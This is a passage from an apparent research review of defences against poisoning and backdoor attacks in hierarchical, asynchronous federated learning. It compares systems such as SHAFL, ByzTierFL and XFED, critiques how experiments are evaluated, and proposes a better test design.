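Few researchers have tested attacks on networks that are both hierarchical and asynchronous. In *Blockchain and signcryption enabled asynchronous federated learning framework in fog computing*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025) point out that existing work concentrates on a single layer of aggregation and gives too little attention to robustness in asynchronous settings.

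The most direct test comes from *Secure Hierarchical Asynchronous Federated Learning with Shuffle Model and Mask–DP* (2026), which presents a system called SHAFL. Its edge servers wait for their clients but report upward asynchronously:

1. Each client picks an edge server at random and trains on the current global model.
2. The clients of each edge server mask their models with noise that cancels out in the sum, and encrypt them. The edge server passes on only the combined model.
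3. A committee, which takes the place of the cloud server, measures the accuracy of each combined model on a shared test dataset. The model's score rises with A_L/(A_L + A_G), where A_L is its accuracy and A_G is the current global model's, and falls with its delay.
4. The committee averages the models that have arrived, weighted by score, and moves the global model part of the way towards the result.

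The tests allowed delays of up to three rounds. On MNIST without attackers, SHAFL was 1.4% less accurate than FedAvg. With 20% of clients malicious, it was 4.6% more accurate than FedAvg. With 40% malicious, it was 12.8% more accurate than FedAvg and 5.1% more accurate than the best competitor. In a second set of tests, it was 71.8% more accurate than FedAvg with 20% malicious clients and 43.4% more accurate with 40%.

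It is unclear whether these figures are percentage points or relative gains. Elsewhere the paper describes a fall in accuracy from 72.73% to 49.18% as a 48.18% decline, which matches neither measure. That fall occurred early in training with FedAvg. The researchers attribute such drops mainly to stale models, which they conclude did more harm at that stage than a limited number of malicious clients.

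SHAFL's scores reduce a bad model's weight less than one might expect. If the global model is 90% accurate, an equally accurate edge model has a ratio of 0.5, and one that guesses at random among ten classes has a ratio of 0.1. If both are delayed by one round, the guessing model still gets a fifth of the accurate model's weight. If only one edge model arrives in time, its score cancels out of the average. A backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged would not lower the score.

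Random assignment also spreads attackers across groups. With groups of five, for example, a third of the groups would contain no attacker if 20% of clients were malicious, but only 8% would if 40% were. The committee would then have few clean models to favour. The edge servers in SHAFL follow the protocol, the clients' data are IID, and the comparison omits the asynchronous defences from earlier sections, so much of the problem remains untested.

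Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ByzTierFL*, sort 100 clients into three tiers by speed and data quality. Each tier averages its clients' models synchronously. A committee then screens the tier models with Krum's scoring rule, a minimum contribution and a two-thirds vote, and gives each aggregator a reputation that builds up over time. With 20% of clients flipping labels, accuracy was as follows:

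| Version | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.8% | 85.3% |
| Without reputations | 88.1% | 75.1% |
| Without tiers | 91.5% | 79.5% |
| Plain averaging instead of screening | 10.5% | 11.2% |

These results provide little evidence about the effects of delay. Xu and colleagues describe aggregation across tiers as asynchronous, but each round ends with one new model for all participants, and they report no test in which a tier's model arrives late.

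The collapse under plain averaging is also surprising, because the same share of label-flipping clients did little harm to an undefended model in Fang and colleagues' asynchronous tests on MNIST. Krum's rule seems unlikely to explain the difference. If each of the three tiers submits one model and one of the models may be malicious, the rule compares each model with its 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 nearest neighbours, so all the scores are zero.

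### Comparing regions that report at different times

There appear to be no published tests of the other defences in networks that are both hierarchical and asynchronous, so how well they would work there can only be inferred from their design.

A cloud server that acts on one edge model at a time cannot take a median across regions, and for the same reason it cannot use SHFL's cloud weights or *SHIELD*'s choice of the best cluster. But it could store the latest model from every edge server and take the median of those each time a new one arrives. With five edge servers, it would store only five models, and the captured server would supply only one of the five values in each median, however often it sent a model.

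The stored models would differ in age, so even honest values would be further apart. The estimates in Gao and colleagues' SecureAFL could partly correct for this, and would take little computation for so few servers. Even if the cloud takes a median, the edge servers would still need to filter their clients' updates. If they take plain averages, three malicious clients in three different groups are enough to control the median of five edge models.

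Other ways of comparing updates reintroduce some waiting. BASGD with one buffer per edge server could withstand two malicious edge servers out of five, but it would have to wait for the slowest region. Catalyst, configured to tolerate one malicious server, would wait for three edge models trained on the same version. Catalyst would need at least seven edge servers to withstand two malicious ones that might send nothing.

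### Filters that see only averages

History filters such as Kardam and SecureAFL rely on an honest participant's updates changing gradually, but an edge server's average can jump when clients join or leave. Suppose that, for one parameter, five of its ten clients have a gradient of 3 and five have −1, which gives an average of 1. If two clients of the first kind leave and two of the second kind replace them, the average falls to 0.2. If the model has moved by 0.1 in the meantime, the ratio of the change in the average to the change in the model is 8. In a stable group, a malicious client that suddenly reversed its gradient from 3 to −3 would change the average by only 0.6, for a ratio of 6, so the filter would give the harmless reassignment a more suspicious score than the attack.

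Yu and colleagues' system reassigns devices periodically, and SHAFL does so every round. The cloud server could clear an edge server's history after each reassignment, but this could also give an attacker a clean record.

A test against trusted data needs neither other regions nor a history, but an average can pass the test even if it includes a malicious client's update. In the earlier AFLGuard example, the server's own update was (3, 4), and the server accepted any update within a distance of 7.5 from it. If nine clients send (3, 4) and the tenth sends (−42, −56), their average is (−1.5, −2), which is exactly 7.5 away. AFLGuard would accept this average and move the model in the opposite direction to the server's update, though it would have rejected the tenth client's update on its own. If the tenth client's update were slightly further away, the cloud server would reject the average and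 discard the nine honest clients' updates too.

The cloud server could send its reference update to the edge servers and let them test each client separately. This would require edge servers that are honest and can read individual updates, and the reference could become outdated while they ran the tests.

### Filtering at the edge

Filters at an edge server that waits for its clients should work as well as they do in a synchronous hierarchy. The clients in a group report together and train from the same copy of the global model, even if that copy is old, so the edge server can take a median of their updates or rank the updates by distance as SHFL does. The edge server must still be honest and able to read the updates, and a median also needs an honest majority in the group. In SHAFL, masks and encryption prevent the edge server from reading individual updates, so the committee has to judge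 whole groups.

An edge server that acts on each update as it arrives loses this advantage, and a few fast attackers can dominate its model. A cloud server that waits for all its edge servers can limit the damage by taking a median across regions. If the cloud server does not wait either, it has only one edge model available for comparison at a time, regardless of how fast the attackers within the group are.

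## What the experiments measure and what they leave out

The figures in the preceding sections come from simulated networks. They depend on the researchers' choices, such as which kind of damage to measure, how to simulate delay and how many clients the attacker controls.

### Measures that disagree

Most papers report accuracy or error rate on clean test data. For backdoors, they also report the attack success rate. Others report the accuracy lost to an attack, but they calculate it in different ways. Pang and colleagues subtract the final accuracy under attack from the best accuracy without one, so some ordinary fluctuation counts as damage. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) compares average accuracy over the last tenth of the training rounds, which smooths out the fluctuation.

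A defence can do well on one measure and badly on another. Gao and colleagues tested the scaling backdoor on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The undefended model had an error of 0.62, almost the same as without an attack, but the backdoor worked every time. Kardam cut the backdoor's success to 3%, but its error rose from 0.63 to 0.76.

The attack success rate can mislead too. Under another backdoor attack, on Fashion-MNIST, the undefended model had an error of 0.90 and an attack success rate of 100%. A model that gave every image the attacker's label would get the same scores. A backdoor is meant to go unnoticed, but the owner of such a model would notice at once that it was broken.

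Zhang and colleagues combine the two measures in one score for a defence:

(accuracy under attack / accuracy without attack) + 1 − attack success rate

A perfect defence scores 2, and the best two in the benchmark reached about 1.75. On Tiny-ImageNet, the undefended model would score 0.97 and Kardam 1.62. A useless ten-class model that always gives the same answer, other than the attacker's label, would score about 1.1, higher than the accurate model with the backdoor. The sum treats losing all accuracy and letting every triggered input through as equally bad, which may be less appropriate for a keyboard than for a traffic-sign reader.

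Results also depend on when researchers measure an attack's success. A backdoor that peaks in round 80 is of little use to the attacker if it has faded by round 100, when the owner releases the model. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, object that research emphasises an attack's peak success and neglects how long that success lasts and how much the attack reduces ordinary accuracy. When they limited attackers to what they considered practical, attacks became less stable and depended more on the dataset.

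### Delay without slow clients

In the SecureAFL tests, the server stores all past versions of the global model. In each round it picks a client at random and gives it a randomly chosen version between 0 and 10 rounds old. Gao and colleagues took this method from the AFLGuard and Zeno++ papers, so much of the evidence on asynchronous defences relies on the same simplification.

Under this method, all clients contribute about equally often. With 50 clients and 20,000 rounds, clients upload about 400 times on average, and nearly all upload between 340 and 460 times. Malicious clients therefore send updates only in proportion to their number.

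The simulated delays are also short for a network of this size. If n clients are always training and every upload creates a new version, the average staleness is n − 1 versions, because the other clients upload n − 1 times, on average, while one client trains. For 50 clients that is 49 versions, but the simulated average is 5, which corresponds to six clients training at any moment. In the test with delays of up to 50 versions, the average was still only 25.

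Simulations that assign delays at random also make lateness independent of the client. A client may be up to date in one round and ten versions behind the next time it sends an update. In a real network, the same slow devices are late every time, and their owners' data may differ from everyone else's. A defence that can handle late updates and unusual data when each occurs alone could still exclude clients that have both.

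Pang and colleagues' simulation is closer to a real network in this respect, because each honest client keeps the same speed throughout. However, PoiSAFL's clients make extra uploads, which complicates the comparison with older attacks.

Simulations can also give an attacker information it could not get in time in practice, such as every client's latest update. Chen, Zhao and colleagues point out that an attacker who needs to see the honest updates before sending its own has to wait for the slowest client and may miss the server's deadline. An asynchronous server has no deadline, but waiting would still slow the attacker down, so an attacker that wanted to act quickly would have to work from older updates.

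### How many attackers are realistic

Most tests make about 20% of the clients malicious. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that this is far too many for a large public system. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. They consider 0.1% a practical share for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires deeper control of the device. With plain averaging, accuracy was as follows:

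| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call this highly robust, which seems generous, since one malicious client in 10,000 lowered accuracy by nine or ten points on two of the three datasets. Their case for simple defences is stronger. With robust rules, 1% of malicious clients lowered accuracy by less than 1% in most settings, and norm clipping protected the model as well as methods that need far more computation. They studied only untargeted attacks, so these results do not cover backdoors.

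Chen, Zhao and colleagues add that random selection further reduces attackers' influence. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients per round, an attacker who wants a 99% chance of controlling at least four of those 10 needs to control about 70 of the 100. They also calculate that any particular client has a 0.001% chance of being picked five times running. But if 20 of the 100 clients are malicious, there is a 61% chance that five successive rounds each include at least one of them. In an asynchronous network, clients upload when they are ready, so random selection may not limit attackers at all.

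The share of malicious clients in one edge group or one buffer can also differ greatly from the share in the whole population. Suppose a million clients report to 10,000 edge servers, 100 to each. An attacker with 51 clients in one group controls that group's median, and therefore the model the group's other clients receive, with only 0.005% of all clients. This hardly affects the global model, but it is enough to harm one factory or campus.

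Attackers can gain from the edge layer even if they are scattered at random. If 1% of the million clients are malicious, 63% of the groups contain at least one. If the edge servers take plain averages, this 1% could corrupt most of the groups' averages and control the global model, even if the cloud server takes a median. Norm clipping at the edge would remove most of the danger, because each client could then add no more than a hundredth of the clipping limit to its group's average. The simple defences that Shejwalkar and colleagues prefer therefore suit this network too, if the edge servers apply them.

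When the server buffers updates, a client's influence also depends on how often it uploads. If honest phones upload once a day and malicious ones every hour, an attacker with 1% of the clients sends about 20% of the updates. Unless the server limits how often each client may contribute, the malicious fraction usually tested can therefore be realistic as a share of updates even if it is unrealistic as a share of devices.

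Gao and colleagues' test on driving data uses a small network of ten clients, each standing for a company, so 20% of the clients is two companies. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely among such clients, because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. This is a judgement about how often attacks would happen, and does not show how much harm one would do.

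### Attackers that never communicate

Many crafted attacks assume that malicious clients share information and send matching updates. In a large botnet, this coordination takes a lot of resources and is easy to detect. Mouri and colleagues designed XFED to test whether attackers need to coordinate.

In XFED, each malicious client computes an honest update from its own data and then shifts it in a harmful direction. It estimates how large the shift can be from how much the global model changed in earlier rounds. The clients do not need to communicate because the server sends them all the same models, so they reach similar estimates.

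Mouri and colleagues made 20% of the clients malicious. On MNIST, where accuracy without an attack was 93–96%, the attacks lowered it by the following number of percentage points:

| Defence | XFED | Strongest of six other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 12.2 | 14.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 21.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 25.2 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 |
| FreqFed | 80.9 | 35.2 |
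| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 |

XFED ruined the models protected by three recent defences but did only moderate damage to those protected by the old rules. A newer, more elaborate defence is therefore not necessarily safer against an attack its designers did not foresee. FLTrust, which uses a trusted dataset, suffered the least damage, but its accuracy on the Purchase data fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when the trusted examples became unbalanced.

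XFED defeated five defences on MNIST, including SignGuard, FLAME and FreqFed, with only 5% of the clients malicious. It also worked in a network of 50,000 clients from which the server picked 500 per round. A random sample that large has nearly the same share of malicious clients as the whole network, so selection gives little protection.

Among its comparison figures, the paper reports the same loss of 74.35 points from Fang and colleagues' attack on plain averaging in three different settings. This looks like a copying error and needs checking. None of these figures is in the table above.

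Mouri and colleagues disagree with Shejwalkar and colleagues' claim that plain averaging is enough in practice. The two sets of results conflict less than this suggests, because XFED's tests start at 1% malicious clients, at least ten times the shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical, and none uses norm clipping alone. The remaining dispute is over how many devices malware could take over, which for Gboard would have to be 50 million phones to reach 5%.

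XFED's tests used one synchronous server. In an asynchronous network, malicious clients would receive different versions of the model, so their estimates would agree less. But honest updates would also vary more, so malicious updates could deviate further without standing out. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger.

### Rankings that change with the settings

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, which covers 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, dataset, training method and data split, shows how easily a ranking can change. The next table gives the accuracy on MNIST under four attacks, averaged over the defences, when clients sent an update after every training step and when they sent one after several.

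| Attack | Every step, IID | Every step, non-IID | Several steps, IID | Several steps, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 93.7% | 98.5% | 91.4% |
| Random noise | 58.0% | 66.2% | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| Sign reversal | 51.5% | 42.3% | 81.4% | 56.6% |
| A Little Is Enough | 88.7% | 31.6% | 53.1% | 56.8% |
| Min-Sum | 87.9% | 26.0% | 91.0% | 24.5% |

Min-Sum did the most damage of the four attacks when clients' data differed, but little when their data was similar. On IID data, "A Little Is Enough" went from the weakest attack to the strongest when clients took several steps between uploads. Papers that each tested only one of these settings could therefore reach different conclusions about which attack matters most.

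The ranking of the defences also changed between experiments. Against model poisoning on MNIST, Krum's mean accuracy was 58.4%, below the 62.4% of plain averaging. Against data poisoning it was among the best, cutting the mean attack success rate from 77% to 29%. Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed for clients whose data differ, had a mean accuracy of 26.4% on non-IID data when clients uploaded every step, compared with 47.0% for plain averaging. Zhang and colleagues combined bucketing with Krum, which keeps only one bucket's average, and attackers had probably contaminated many of the buckets.

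Under model poisoning, only FLTrust kept an average accuracy of around 80% on non-IID data. The benchmark has a single server, and every client takes part in every round, so its rankings may change in networks with edge servers or delayed updates.

The choice of dataset is a wider problem. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluated 50 defences, warns that some datasets are so simple that models trained on them resist attack even without a defence. Only 20% of the evaluations used FEMNIST, which groups handwritten digits and letters by writer, so the data differ naturally between clients.

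### Guessing the number of attackers

Many defences need to know how many attackers to expect, and experimenters often supply the true number. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) prove what harm a wrong guess can do in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*. Let n be the number of clients, f the true number of Byzantine clients and f̂ the number the defence is built to withstand.

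If f̂ is too low, the error may have no limit. Suppose two attackers each send −20, four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and a trimmed mean is set to handle one attacker. It drops one −20 and the 1.4, and the remaining values average about −4.3. If the attackers each send −2,000 instead, the average is about −499. The theorem shows that a rule with a guarantee for f̂ attackers can lose all protection when there is one more, although not every rule does.

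If f̂ is high enough, the error has a limit of the same form as in Dahan and Levy's definition of a robust rule: a constant, here called κ, times the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. No rule that withstands f̂ attackers can guarantee a κ smaller than

f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

Chen, Zhang and Huang also construct a rule whose κ is at most 84 times this minimum, so the formula correctly describes how the cost grows. For 50 clients, the smallest possible κ is:

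| Attackers the rule expects | None present | 10 present |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 0.92 | 1.50 |

When a defence is set for 20 attackers but there are only 10, the minimum squared error triples. The median doesn't require an estimate of the number of attackers, but even with none present its κ is 0.92, as high as that of a trimmed mean set for 24.

Because κ multiplies the variation among honest updates, overestimating the number of attackers does little harm when clients are alike and much more when their data or staleness differ. The theorem covers synchronous training with one server, but the formula suggests a problem for small edge groups. If 10% of a large population is malicious and groups of ten form at random, a defence that assumes one attacker per group underestimates the number in 26% of groups. Assuming three reduces this to 1%, but raises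 the minimum κ from 0.125 to 0.5 in groups with one attacker.

### A test that would separate the causes

An informative experiment would vary depth, delay, upload speed and data independently. The Newcastle study could not do this because its deeper networks also trained for longer. The random-delay method helps because a simulated server can give any client a model of any age, so the experimenter can vary staleness and who uploads separately.

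| Factor | Settings to compare | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | no edge layer, one, two | training rounds per client; each client's weight in the global model |
| Delay | average staleness of 0, 5 and 50 versions | the order in which clients upload |
| Upload speed | malicious clients send 10%, 20% or 40% of updates | number of malicious clients; staleness |
| Data | alike everywhere; different between clients; different between regions | data per client; overall mix of classes |

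Testing every combination of factors takes 81 settings for each pair of attack and defence, or 405 runs with five repeats. Changing one factor at a time would take only nine settings, but would miss cases such as slow clients that also have rare data. An extra run should replace the fast attackers with more ordinary ones that together send the same 40% of updates. This would show whether a defence responds to the number of malicious clients or to the number of updates they send.

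The attacks should include a backdoor and an untargeted attack adapted to the defence, with the malicious clients first scattered and then concentrated in a few groups. The number of attackers each defence is set to tolerate should stay the same in every run, including runs with no attackers. The results should include clean accuracy, attack success rate and the share of honest updates rejected, for both the global model and the worst-served region.
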